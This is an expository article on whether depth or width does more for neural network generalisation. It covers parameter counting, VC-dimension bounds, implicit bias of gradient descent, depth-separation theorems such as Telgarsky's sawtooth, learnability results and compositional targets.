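# Depth versus width in the generalisation of neural networks

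## What it means to compare depth with width

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It applies a series of matrices to its input, with a simple nonlinear step after each one but the last. Engineers can enlarge a network by adding matrices, which makes it deeper, or by making each matrix bigger, which makes it wider. Theorists have long asked which does more for performance on data the network has not seen, and why. There is still no general answer. In *Sliding Networks* (2026), a study of network designs that contain many similar blocks, a single block gave the lowest training loss on a small text-copying task, but in a GPT-2 language model, twelve or twenty-four blocks did much better than one. The networks within each comparison had equal parameter counts. The paper acknowledges lacking "a theory, or even a reliable intuition, for when depth should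 beat width".

### A network with 37 parameters

Take a network with two inputs and one output. Its first hidden layer has four units. Each unit multiplies the two inputs by two weights, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A second hidden layer of four units does the same to the four numbers from the first, and the output is a weighted sum of the last four numbers plus a bias:

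f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

The ReLUs make the graph of the function a set of flat pieces that meet at creases. Without them, the three matrices could be replaced by a single matrix, their product, and the graph would be a plane.

Depth here means the number of weight matrices in sequence, so this network has depth three. Some papers count only hidden layers and would give it depth two. Width means the number of units in a hidden layer, here four. The first layer has 4×2 weights and 4 biases, the second has 4×4 weights and 4 biases, and the output has 4 weights and 1 bias, which makes 12 + 20 + 5 = 37 parameters. For d inputs, depth L and width k, the count is kd + (L−2)k² + Lk + 1 (*Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks*, 2026).

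That formula is quadratic in width and linear in depth, so the two trade off unevenly. Removing one hidden layer from the example reduces its depth to two and leaves 17 parameters. The remaining hidden layer would need nine units to bring the total back to 37. A network of depth four and width three also has 37 parameters.

Training starts from random weights and a set of examples, each an input with its correct output. A loss E(θ) measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, where θ stands for all the parameters. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating the update θ ← θ − η∇E(θ), with a small step size η. The training error is the error on these examples. The test error is the error on fresh examples from the same source, and it measures generalisation, which is the network's performance on examples it wasn't trained on.

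### Three things "depth helps" can mean

The claim that depth helps may be about expressivity, meaning which functions a network of a given shape can represent or approximate with some choice of weights. The strongest results of this kind are depth separations, such as the proof in *Every Layer Counts* (2026) that one extra ReLU layer can cut the necessary width from exponential to polynomial in the number of inputs. The claim may instead be about sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given test error. Or it may be that, of the many solutions that fit the training examples equally well, gradient descent finds a better one in the deeper network. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), similarly distinguishes between expressive capacity, optimisation and selection, and generalisation.

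Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. A function can have a compact deep representation that gradient descent never reaches. Two networks can also represent exactly the same functions but learn different ones in training, as a two-parameter example below shows.

### The worst case counts against depth

The VC-dimension is the classical tool for sample complexity. A family of yes-or-no classifiers shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points, some member of the family reproduces the labels. The VC-dimension is the size of the largest set the family can shatter. Straight lines in the plane can produce all eight labellings of three points that do not lie on one line, but they cannot produce all sixteen labellings of any set of four points, so their VC-dimension is three. The number of examples that guarantees a low test error, whatever the source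 of the data, grows in proportion to the VC-dimension.

For ReLU networks, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, pinned it down almost completely. Write P for the number of parameters and L for the depth. The largest VC-dimension such a network can have lies between

c · P L log(P/L) and C · P L log P,

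where c and C are fixed constants. Roughly, then, it grows as parameters times depth.

The factor of depth comes from storing labels in the digits of the weights. To reproduce an arbitrary table of yes-or-no labels with n columns and m rows, a network can store each column as the binary digits of a single weight, so that n weights hold nm labels. The first layer selects the weight for the right column, and the later layers strip off its digits, a few at a time, until they reach the right row. With more layers, the network can read more digits from each weight. Units that output only 0 or 1 cannot pass the remaining digits along, and the VC-dimension of networks made of such units grows as P log P at any depth.

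If a network with a million parameters goes from depth two to depth twenty, the upper bound rises tenfold and the lower bound about eightfold. By this worst-case measure, depth is a disadvantage at a fixed parameter count, because the deeper network can memorise more arbitrary labels and the guarantee therefore requires more examples.

If depth helps at equal size, the benefit must come from something the worst case leaves out. It could come from the target function. Suppose a network of depth twenty can represent the target with 10,000 parameters, while one of depth two needs a million. The product P × L is then 200,000 for the deep network and two million for the shallow one, so the deep network does better even by this measure. The benefit could also come from the solution that training reaches. The VC-dimension covers every possible setting of the weights, including digit-storing ones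 like those above, which gradient descent may never come near.

### Overparameterisation and implicit bias

Fitting the 37-parameter network to ten examples puts ten equations on 37 unknowns, so if an exact fit exists, there is usually a 27-dimensional family of exact fits. Some members of this family compute the same function. For example, doubling the weights and bias going into a ReLU unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's output unchanged. Other members agree on the ten examples but differ almost everywhere else. A network with enough parameters to fit its training data in many different ways is overparameterised.

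Most networks in practical use are overparameterised, so many different solutions fit their training data perfectly. Vardi (2022) notes in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that most of these solutions generalise badly, yet networks trained by gradient methods tend to generalise well, even with no penalty on large weights. Test error can even fall a second time as engineers add parameters beyond the point of perfect fit, a pattern known as double descent. Neither expressivity nor training error can explain why the trained networks generalise well, because an overparameterised network can represent both good and bad solutions with zero training error. That leaves the training method. Its tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others, without a penalty term that favours them, is called its implicit bias.

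The simplest case is a linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fitted to a single example, with input (1, 2) and correct output 5. Every pair of parameters with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). On the new input (1, 0), these three pairs predict 5, 3 and 1, so they generalise differently.

Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 2). The loss is E(w) = (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², and its gradient is 2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) times the training input (1, 2), so every step moves the weights along that direction. Weights that start at zero therefore stay on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2), and the only perfect fit on that line is (1, 2). It is also the perfect fit closest to zero, with Euclidean norm √5, compared with √10 for (3, 1) and 5 for (5, 0).

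Theorists often replace the steps with gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. The update becomes the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇E(θ), which here has the exact solution w(t) = (1 − e^(−10t)) · (1, 2).

The argument carries over to any number n of examples with more than n unknowns. Put the inputs in the rows of a matrix X, assume the rows are linearly independent, and collect the correct outputs in a vector y. Gradient descent from zero, with a small enough step, converges to

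w* = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

a result that *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) states with its conditions. The proof has two parts, which *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) sets out as lemmas: gradient descent never leaves the space that the rows of X span, and only one perfect fit lies in that space. Any other fit is w* plus some vector z at right angles to all the rows. By Pythagoras its squared norm is ‖w*‖² + ‖z‖², so w* is the shortest.

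The fit that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. If it starts at (2, −1), which is at right angles to (1, 2), it leaves that part of the weights unchanged and ends at (3, 1). In general, it reaches the fit nearest to its starting point. *Direction Matters* (2020) notes that the same holds for stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a few examples, because the gradient for each example also lies in the span of the data. The fit can also depend on the algorithm. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) studies methods that measure distance differently, and these can reach different fits.

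The way the weights enter the function also affects which solution training finds, and depth changes how they enter. The same linear function can be written with each weight as a difference of two squares, w₁ = u₁² − v₁² and w₂ = u₂² − v₂², and trained by adjusting the u's and v's. This amounts to a network of depth two whose layers share their weights, and it can represent the same functions as the plain linear model. Yet if all four numbers start at the same tiny value, gradient flow approaches the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, by a result that Vardi reviews. In the example, that fit is (0, 2.5), which predicts 0 for the new input, whereas the plain linear model predicted 1. For products of full matrices, a related effect can bias training towards solutions of low rank.

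*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that with ReLUs and high-dimensional data, gradient descent can still end near a least-norm solution. But that solution is a linear fit to only some of the training examples, and which ones may depend on the data.

### What to hold equal

An experiment that compares depth with width must keep something fixed, and the choice can decide the result. The easiest comparison adds layers at a fixed width, but this also adds parameters, so the deeper network may do better only because it is larger. In *Falcon Perception* (2026), a report on a model that processes images and text together, a network of 20 layers and width 384 scored 46.4 on the main accuracy measure. A network of the same width with 72 layers scored above 50. But a 20-layer network of width 768, with about as many parameters as the 72-layer one,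 scored 53.2.

Fixing the parameter count removes that advantage, but it also means that a deeper network must be narrower. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the count is roughly proportional to depth times width squared (*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, 2026), so a network with four times the depth must have half the width. (Depth in transformers usually means the number of blocks. Each block contains several weight matrices in sequence, so the block count is proportional to depth as defined above.) The best shape often lies somewhere between very deep and very wide. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a study of transformers that classify particle jets, found such a shape at each of four sizes from 10 to 100 million parameters, and the best shape became wider relative to its depth as the networks grew.

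A third option is to fix the amount of computation, which people measure either in arithmetic operations or in time. The two can disagree, because a processor can carry out the operations within a layer in parallel but has to finish one layer before it starts the next. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, trained image-classifying transformers of different shapes and recorded all the costs. Four of them show the problem:

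| Blocks | Feedforward width | Parameters (millions) | Billion operations per image | Milliseconds per image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1024 | 93.4 | 4.43 | 0.64 | 61.8% |
| 12 | 3072 | 101.5 | 4.44 | 0.35 | 58.3% |
| 24 | 1024 | 50.8 | 2.25 | 0.32 | 55.7% |
| 12 | 4096 | 173.1 | 7.80 | 0.68 | 63.3% |

The first two networks have nearly the same number of parameters and operations, and the deep one scores 3.5 points higher. Under a limit of 0.4 milliseconds per image, the 48-block network is too slow, and the 24-block network, which is fast enough, scores 2.6 points lower than the wide one. Under a limit of about 0.65 milliseconds, the 48-block network scores lower than the 12-block network of width 4096, which has almost twice as many parameters. However, the wider network is not always better for a given time. At 0.22 milliseconds, 16 blocks of width 1024 reached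 51.5%, against 50.3% for 12 blocks of width 1536.

Whether deeper or wider models train more efficiently also depends on the measure. McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Gemstones*, trained 22 language models of varied shape and found that deeper ones reached a given loss with fewer operations, while wider ones reached it in fewer hours of processor time. They attribute the second result partly to the way they divided the work among processors, so it may not hold on another system. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) points out that the intermediate values a network stores during training grow with depth times width, while its parameters grow with depth times width squared. At equal parameter count, a 36-layer model therefore stores about twice as many of these values as a 9-layer one and needs more memory to hold them.

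Networks of different shapes also train best at different step sizes. Dehghani and colleagues kept the default settings for every shape, which may have favoured some of them. *How to scale your HEP ML models* used the best step size and batch size (the number of examples per update) for each shape. This takes more compute but makes it less likely that a difference in tuning will be mistaken for an effect of depth.

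## Sawtooth functions and what depth can represent cheaply

Some functions are cheap for a deep network to represent and expensive for a shallow one. The standard example has a single input, and school algebra is enough to check it. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, built it from the tent map,

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2),

on the interval from 0 to 1. Up to x = 1/2 the second ReLU is zero, so T(x) = 2x. Beyond that point T(x) = 2x − 4(x − 1/2) = 2 − 2x. The graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0.

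Composing T with itself gives a function whose four linear pieces have slopes 4, −4, 4 and −4. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces a complete tent. As x goes on to 1, T(x) falls back to 0, and T(T(x)) traces a second tent. Each further composition doubles the number of pieces and their steepness, so k copies of T in sequence give a sawtooth with 2^k pieces.

A network can compute this sawtooth with two units per hidden layer. The first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1/2). T(x) is a weighted sum of those two numbers, so the second layer can compute ReLU(T(x)) and ReLU(T(x) − 1/2). Each later layer applies T once more in the same way. For k = 10, the network has ten hidden layers, 20 hidden units and 61 parameters, and its graph has 1,024 pieces.

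In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU unit can bend the graph at only one point. The sawtooth with 1,024 pieces bends at 1,023 points inside the interval, so such a network needs at least 1,023 hidden units and 3,070 parameters to compute it. One more composition adds two units to the deep network but roughly doubles the size of the shallow one.

### Folding and counting pieces

Amrami and Goldberg (2021), in *A Simple Geometric Proof for the Benefit of Depth in ReLU Networks*, compare the deep construction to folding a sheet of paper several times and cutting it once, which produces many copies of the cut. Their example is a network that decides whether a point in the plane lies inside a regular polygon. The network folds the plane along one line of symmetry after another until a single edge remains, then checks the point against that edge. For a polygon with 1,024 sides, this takes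 depth eleven and at most four units per layer.

The sawtooth needs few parameters because its pieces are copies. A network with 61 parameters cannot set 1,024 slopes independently, so an irregular function with 1,024 pieces does not allow the same saving. *On the Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (Holstermann, 2023) shows that the number of pieces alone does not determine whether a network can represent a function. Its example rises with slope 3 until x = 1/3, falls with slope −3 until x = 2/3 and then rises again. This function has only three pieces, yet no ReLU network of width two can compute it on the whole line, at any depth.

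Piece counts do give an upper limit on what a network can represent. If one function has a pieces and another has b, their sum has at most a + b, while their composition can have as many as ab. Adding units to a layer adds functions together, and adding a layer composes them. Telgarsky deduced that a ReLU network with one input, depth L and m units per layer has at most (2m)^L pieces, with the width in the base and the depth in the exponent. Holstermann's thesis gives the exact maximum. When every hidden layer has at least three units, it is the product of (width + 1) over the hidden layers, and layers of two units have a slightly different formula. For 20 hidden units, the maximum depends on their arrangement as follows:

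| Arrangement of 20 hidden units | Depth | Most pieces possible |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 20 | 2 | 21 |
| Two layers of 10 | 3 | 121 |
| Four layers of 5 | 5 | 1,296 |
| Five layers of 4 | 6 | 3,125 |
| Six layers of 3, then one of 2 | 8 | 12,288 |
| Ten layers of 2 | 11 | 2,047 |

Holstermann proved that layers of three units, with at most two layers of two at the end, give the most pieces for any fixed number of units. The deepest arrangement gives fewer because a layer of two units is a bottleneck.

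### From exact representation to approximation

A shallow network that cannot reproduce the sawtooth exactly might still come close, and in practice that would be enough. Piece counts rule this out too. Take the 1,024 points 0, 1/1024, 2/1024 and so on, and label them alternately 0 and 1. The sawtooth with k = 10 passes through every label. Suppose another network has t pieces, and read its output as a 1 wherever it is at least 1/2. The output can cross 1/2 at most 2t − 1 times, so the network's answer stays constant on each of at most 2t intervals. The true labels alternate, so in any interval that contains three or more of the points, at least a third of the answers are wrong. The intervals with only one or two points contain at most 4t points between them. With n points in all, the error rate is therefore at least

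(n − 4t) / 3n.

A network of depth two with 100 hidden units has at most 101 pieces, so it gets at least 20% of the 1,024 points wrong, whatever its weights.

In *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, Telgarsky (2016) extended the argument to any number of inputs and to the average error over the unit cube. For every whole number k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units can approximate to an average error below 1/64. The theorem also covers shallow networks with other kinds of unit, such as units that output the maximum of their inputs.

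The theorem doesn't prove that the deep network needs fewer units until k = 13, where that network has 4,402 layers. At k = 10 the deep network has 3,012 units, and the theorem rules out only shallower networks of up to 1,024 units. At k = 20 the deep network has 24,012 units, and a network of 20 layers needs more than a million. Later proofs give stronger results. *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) raises the lower bound for ReLU networks from order 2^k to order 2^(k²) at the same two depths. In one dimension, Holstermann's version shows a saving in units for much smaller networks. Some network with 25 hidden layers of three units computes a function that any network with five hidden layers of fewer than 80 units approximates with an average error of at least 1/9.

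All of these results measure a network's size by its number of units. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, argue that the size of the weights is the better measure for overparameterised networks. In the sawtooth network, the weights that enter each unit after the first layer are 2 and −4, whose absolute values sum to 6. These sums multiply from layer to layer, and over ten layers they reach 6^10, about 60 million, even without the biases. A network with one hidden layer can produce the same sawtooth with output weights whose absolute values sum to about 2.1 million, so the deep network is larger by this measure. Nakhleh and Nowak prove that for ReLU networks with one input, under a bound on a norm of this kind, extra depth enlarges the set of available functions by at most a constant factor, however many layers there are. The sawtooth oscillates rapidly because of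 rescaling at every layer, which increases the norm.

Telgarsky had already pointed out that the sawtooth's steepest slope is 2^k, and that the advantage of depth could disappear in a statistical analysis based on slopes. At k = 10, changing the input by 1/1024 can move the output from 0 to 1, and few quantities that people want to predict are that sensitive.

### One extra layer in many dimensions

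In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015), Eldan and Shamir proved that going from depth two to depth three can exponentially reduce the number of units needed when the number of inputs, d, is large, even without exponentially steep functions. Their target function is approximately radial, meaning its value depends almost entirely on the length ‖x‖ of the input vector. A depth-three network can compute it with a width proportional to d^(19/4). Every depth-two network with at most c·e^(cd) units has a mean squared error of at least c, where c is a positive constant independent of d. The theorem holds for nearly all common activation functions, whatever the weights of the depth-two network.

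Depth-three networks suit radial functions because these functions can be computed in two steps. Groups of units in the first hidden layer approximate the square of each coordinate, and the squares sum to ‖x‖². The second hidden layer then applies a function of one variable to that sum.

Eldan and Shamir show that depth two fails by using the Fourier transform, which breaks a function into waves, each with a direction and a frequency. A hidden unit in a network of depth two computes a function of v·x alone, where v is its weight vector. The unit's output does not change when x moves at right angles to v, so all its waves run along v, and its Fourier transform lies on a single line through the origin. The transform of a network with N hidden units lies on N such lines.

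The argument also needs a suitable input distribution. Eldan and Shamir use the density φ², where φ is the function whose Fourier transform equals 1 on a ball of volume one around the origin and 0 elsewhere. The mean squared error between a network f and the target g is then the squared distance between fφ and gφ, which the Fourier transform preserves. Multiplying by φ thickens each line in the network's Fourier transform into a tube with the radius of the ball. Far from the origin, in d dimensions, N tubes cover only a fraction of about N·e^(−d) of the directions. Eldan and Shamir chose a radial target, whose transform spreads evenly over all directions, with substantial content at high frequencies, far from the origin. Unless N is exponentially large in d, most of that content falls outside the tubes, where no choice of weights can reproduce it.

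Venturi, Jelassi and colleagues (2021), in *Depth separation beyond radial functions*, showed that the same strategy works for some functions that are not radial, namely waves whose direction and frequency change from one region of the input space to another. They also proved that if a deep network has weights and activation slopes below a fixed bound, and its inputs come from a ball of fixed radius, a depth-two network can approximate it to any fixed accuracy with a number of units polynomial in d. The degree of the polynomial may rise with the required accuracy. An exponential gap at fixed accuracy therefore requires that, as d grows, the target oscillate faster or the data spread further out.

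### The circuit barrier

Eldan and Shamir's proof separates depth two from depth three. Similar gaps seem likely between greater depths, such as five and six, but in 2020 Vardi and Shamir showed that proofs of this kind face a serious obstacle beyond depth four. The obstacle comes from threshold circuits, whose units output only 0 or 1. ReLU networks can imitate threshold circuits of similar depth, so proving that a function needs exponentially many units in a ReLU network of some fixed depth would also prove that small threshold circuits of about that depth can't compute it. Circuit theorists had tried for decades to prove limits of this sort.

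Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, describe the obstacle as a natural-proof barrier. The term comes from a theorem that most known techniques for proving circuit limits, if they worked on strong enough circuits, would also break pseudorandom functions that cryptographers believe to be secure. The barrier concerns what theorists can prove and leaves open whether the gaps exist.

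Telgarsky's theorems avoid the barrier because their depths grow with k. A separation much weaker than an exponential one also exists at every fixed depth. *Sharp Representation Theorems for ReLU Networks with Precise Dependence on Depth* (Bresler and Nagaraj, 2020) defines a class of functions for each number of ReLU layers and proves that networks with fewer layers approximate it at a strictly worse rate as the number of units grows. The historical overview in Mukherjee and Talukdar's survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) lists Eldan and Shamir's theorem as the only exponential separation between two fixed depths, but *Every Layer Counts*, from the same year, also proves an exponential saving from one extra ReLU layer.

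### Replacing width with depth

Width gives ReLU networks no comparable advantage over depth, because narrow networks can approximate wide, shallow ones without enormous depth. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved this in *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks* (2022), answering a question that Lu and colleagues had posed in 2017. For any ReLU network with d inputs, width n and depth L, some network of width at most max(5d, 10) matches its output to within ε, except on a set of inputs with arbitrarily small probability. The result assumes that the inputs come from a bounded region with no extreme concentration of probability. The narrow network has on the order of n²L² parameters, times a logarithmic factor, while the wide one has on the order of n²L.

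The construction encodes a whole layer as one number by rounding each unit's output to a fixed number of binary digits and joining the digits of all the units end to end. To simulate a unit of the next layer, the narrow network reads the digits of one input at a time, multiplies that input by its weight and adds the result to a running total. It reads the digits by applying the tent map. Doubling a binary fraction moves its digits one place to the left, so repeated tent maps can bring any digit to the front.

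The parameter count doesn't show how deep the new network is. A network with ten inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units has about a million parameters. Its replacement is at most 50 units wide but has millions of layers, because it handles the million weights one after another. This would be impractical on real hardware, but the theorem is about representation. Reducing width requires only polynomially more parameters, while reducing depth can require exponentially more. Vardi and colleagues also show that a width of d + 2 is enough if the parameter count grows by roughly another factor of d, and that the weights can stay below a fixed bound if it grows by another factor of about nL.

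A network with one input and one unit per layer cannot approximate even a single tent, however deep it is. Each layer computes a function that either never falls or never rises, and composing such functions gives another of the same kind. Two units per layer are enough for the tent, and Hanin and Sellke proved that they are enough to approximate any continuous function on an interval. For d inputs and a single output, the minimum width at which ReLU networks can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region is d + 1.

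The minimum width is less completely known for networks with several outputs. Yang, Zhou and Zhou (2025) collect the known bounds in *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation*. For ReLU networks with p outputs, the minimum lies between d + 1 and d + p. For two inputs and two outputs, it is four. Yang and colleagues extend the same two bounds to several smooth or leaky variants of ReLU. The minimum depth does not grow with d. A network of depth two can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if it is wide enough and its activation function is continuous and not a polynomial.

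### Whether gradient descent can find the deep solution

None of these theorems shows that gradient descent can find the weights. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, tested whether it can, using classification problems built on fractals. The construction replaces a cube with r smaller copies that lie inside it without touching, does the same to every copy, and repeats this n times. Positive examples come from inside the final set, at a small distance from its edges, and negative examples come from outside it. A deep network can fold the copies on top of one another, as in the polygon example. In d dimensions, a network of width 5dr and depth 2n + 1 classifies every example correctly, while a network of fixed depth needs a width that grows exponentially with n.

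The difficulty for shallow networks depends on where the negative examples lie. A shallow network can do well without the fine detail if most of them lie in the large gaps left by the first few rounds of shrinking, because it can recognise those gaps. If they all lie in the tiny gaps left by the last round, it can do little better than chance.

Training also fails in the second case. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved this for the Cantor set, which is made by removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining part, and so on. A randomly initialised ReLU network bends at a limited number of points. The intervals that remain after many rounds have a tiny total length, so with high probability none of the bends falls inside them, and the network is linear on each one. Positive and negative examples have the same average position within each interval, so their effects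 on a linear function cancel and the gradient is exactly zero. Gradient descent therefore never changes the weights, and the error stays at 50%, even in a network deep enough to represent the answer.

The proof assumes one input, a particular range of initial weights, a fixed initial bias and the gradient over the full distribution. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that the noise in stochastic gradient descent would be unlikely to help, because the loss is flat almost everywhere. The guarantee also applies only to extremely fine fractals. For a network of depth 10 and width 100, and a failure probability of 99%, the bound requires about 45 rounds. The resulting intervals are narrower than 10^(−21), which is finer than standard 64-bit arithmetic can resolve over most of the input range.

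Their experiments found the effect at a much coarser scale. They trained networks on 50,000 examples from a two-dimensional Cantor set built in five rounds. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the rounds, deeper networks did better and used their parameters more efficiently, and a wide enough depth-five network reached almost zero error. As the negative examples moved into the finer gaps, the accuracy of the best depth-five network fell sharply. On one of the other fractals, the Sierpinski triangle, the position of the negative examples made no difference once the networks were wide enough, perhaps because five rounds of that fractal produce relatively few regions. The reported accuracies are somewhat optimistic, because the experimenters picked the best point of each run by its performance on the test data.

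Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that, in general, if shallow networks can do no better than chance on a problem, gradient methods cannot solve it with deep networks either. Two years later, with Yehudai and Shamir, they proved a version of this. A network weakly approximates a target if it beats the trivial constant prediction by at least 1/p(n), where p is some polynomial and n measures the difficulty of the problem. They showed that if networks of depth three cannot weakly approximate a target even at a width that grows faster than any polynomial in n, then gradient descent on any network of polynomial size stays close to its initial loss for any polynomial number of steps.

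The proof relies on the fact that each component of the gradient depends on the correlation between the target and the rate at which the network's output changes with one parameter. At a standard initialisation, this rate varies smoothly with the input, so a network of depth three can approximate it. If the target is almost uncorrelated with every such network, it is also almost uncorrelated with each of these rates. The weights therefore barely move, and the same argument applies at the next step.

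Telgarsky's sawtooth, the best-known demonstration of the power of depth, meets the condition. Thresholding it at height 1/2 labels alternate narrow stripes +1 and −1, and the contributions of neighbouring stripes to the gradient almost cancel. Gradient descent from a standard initialisation therefore cannot learn the function, even though a network with n layers can represent it.

Malach and colleagues state most of the limits of their 2021 theorem themselves. It assumes exact gradients over the whole data distribution. Extending it to stochastic gradient descent is much harder, because Abbe and Sandon proved in 2020 that neural networks trained on one example at a time can run any efficient learning algorithm. The smoothness condition excludes ReLU networks, although Malach and colleagues expected the proof to extend to them. The width of the depth-three comparison network may be exponential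 in the number of inputs, so the result is informative only when the number of inputs stays fixed and the target grows steeper.

Functions that small, shallow networks can represent may also be hard to learn. A small depth-two network can represent the parity of a hidden subset of n bits, but the same paper shows that no efficient algorithm can learn it using only approximate averages over the data. Many standard learning methods fall under this restriction.

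The theorem does not apply to Eldan and Shamir's radial functions. Networks of depth two seem able to approximate them slightly, which is all that weak approximation requires, and Malach and colleagues left open whether gradient descent could learn them accurately at depth three. A shallow network meets the condition they prove necessary if it does a little better than chance, and a deeper network might still reach a far lower error on the same problem, as it did on the coarse fractals. If depth helps trained networks through expressivity, it is most likely to do so on targets like these, which a shallow network can approximate slightly and a deeper one much more accurately, perhaps with fewer examples.

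## Compositional targets and the number of examples needed

A compositional function feeds the outputs of simple functions into other simple functions. Suppose eight functions each take two of 16 inputs, four more functions each take two of the eight outputs, and so on until one number is left. The result depends on all 16 inputs, but a learner that exploits this structure only has to learn 15 functions of two variables rather than one function of 16. A deep network looks well suited to this task because its layers also feed their outputs into other layers.

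### The best possible error rate

Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, calculated how much the structure can save when the training outputs contain random noise. The answer depends on the smoothness β of the functions, which is roughly the number of derivatives they have. If a function of d variables has smoothness β and no other known structure, the mean squared error of even the best method shrinks only as

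n^(−2β/(2β + d))

as the number of examples n grows. With many inputs this is extremely slow. For a compositional function whose components each have t variables and smoothness β of at least 1, t replaces d in the formula. If the components differ, the hardest one sets the rate.

In the 16-input example with β = 2, the error shrinks as n^(−2/3), while for a generic function of 16 variables it shrinks as n^(−1/5). Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 32 times as many examples in the first case and 100,000 times as many in the second.

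Deep ReLU networks reach the compositional rate up to a factor of log³ n, and Schmidt-Hieber proved that no method can beat the rate itself. The network needs enough layers, but they do not have to correspond to the components. For the 16-input example, the theorem requires at least 12 log₂ n hidden layers, or about 240 for a million examples. The network may have more parameters than examples, but only about n^(1/3) log n of them, up to a constant factor, may be nonzero. Layers beyond the required depth weaken the guarantee, much as they raise the VC-dimension.

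The theorem describes the network with the lowest training error among all sparse networks of this kind. A network whose training error is well above that minimum has a test error at least proportional to the gap. Gradient descent therefore achieves the rate only if it nearly minimises the training error over the sparse networks, and Schmidt-Hieber left open whether it does.

The theorem also does not show that shallow networks do worse. Schmidt-Hieber proved that deep networks learn faster than a wavelet method, which fits a weighted sum of fixed local wave patterns. The proof uses targets of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h is an unknown function of one variable. Wavelets cannot exploit the fact that only the sum matters, but a depth-two network can, because each of its hidden units can compute that sum and apply its own nonlinear function to it.

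### Unlimited width and small weights

A comparison between depths also needs a proof that shallow networks fail. Proving that shallow networks need many units is not enough in the overparameterised case, because they already have many. In *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024) therefore allow unlimited width and measure a network by the sum of its squared weights. Their learning rule is to find the best trade-off between this sum and the training error, which is also the aim of weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.

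The target takes two unit vectors with d entries each, multiplies their inner product by √d and applies a sawtooth with 3d cycles between −1 and 1. Depth three suits this target because one hidden layer can approximate the inner product and the next can compute the sawtooth. The depth-three learner reaches a mean squared error of ε with on the order of d^15/ε² examples. The depth-two learner has an expected error of at least 0.0001 unless the number of examples grows exponentially with d, even if someone who knows the target picks the best of the learner's possible trade-offs.

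The depth-two learner fails because fitting the examples takes smaller weights than approximating the target. When d is large, a depth-two network can fit n training examples with a sum of squared weights roughly proportional to n, but coming close to the target everywhere takes a sum exponential in d. Until n is exponential in d, some network that fits the examples but misses the target has smaller weights than any that generalises, so the learner never selects one that generalises. At depth three, a network close to the target has a sum of order d^(5/2). The gap between training and test error is at most of the order of that sum cubed divided by √n, or d^(15/2)/√n, so the number of examples needed to keep this bound small grows as d^15.

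Parkinson and colleagues also proved that no such gap exists in the other direction. If a depth-two learner of this kind needs only polynomially many examples for a family of targets on the same inputs, so does a depth-three learner, because it takes little for an extra layer to pass its inputs along unchanged. The bound for depth three grows roughly as the sixth power of the number of examples depth two needs. The theorem therefore allows for targets on which depth two needs fewer examples, but only polynomially fewer.

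This separation concerns a norm-constrained learner and ignores the path that training takes. It also depends on having many input variables. With only one, Nakhleh and Nowak found that depth gives at most a constant-factor improvement under a similar limit on the weights. Like Telgarsky's sawtooth, the target becomes steeper as the problem grows, and nobody has proved a gap of this kind for targets of bounded steepness. With d = 10, the depth-three guarantee requires about 10^15 examples, which is far from practical, although Parkinson and colleagues expect that fewer would be enough.

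### Data from a hierarchy of rules

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, trained networks on artificial data whose structure they controlled. Their Random Hierarchy Model generates each input from its class label, much as a grammar generates a sentence. A rule replaces the label with s high-level symbols, further rules replace each of these with s lower-level symbols, and after L rounds the resulting d = s^L symbols form the input. Each symbol has m alternative rules, which the experimenters draw at random once and then fix. The generator picks one of the m at random each time it replaces a symbol. The strings that one symbol can produce are synonyms. No string comes from two different symbols, so the input always determines the label. The network trains only on the inputs and labels.

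Take eight classes, eight symbols per level, eight rules per symbol, s = 2 and L = 3. An input then has eight symbols, and there are 8^8, or about 16.8 million, different inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need about

n_c · m^L

examples, where n_c is the number of classes. In this case that is 4,096. Networks of depth two need a fixed fraction of all the possible inputs. A fourth level would multiply the requirement for deep networks by eight and the number of possible inputs by 16.8 million.

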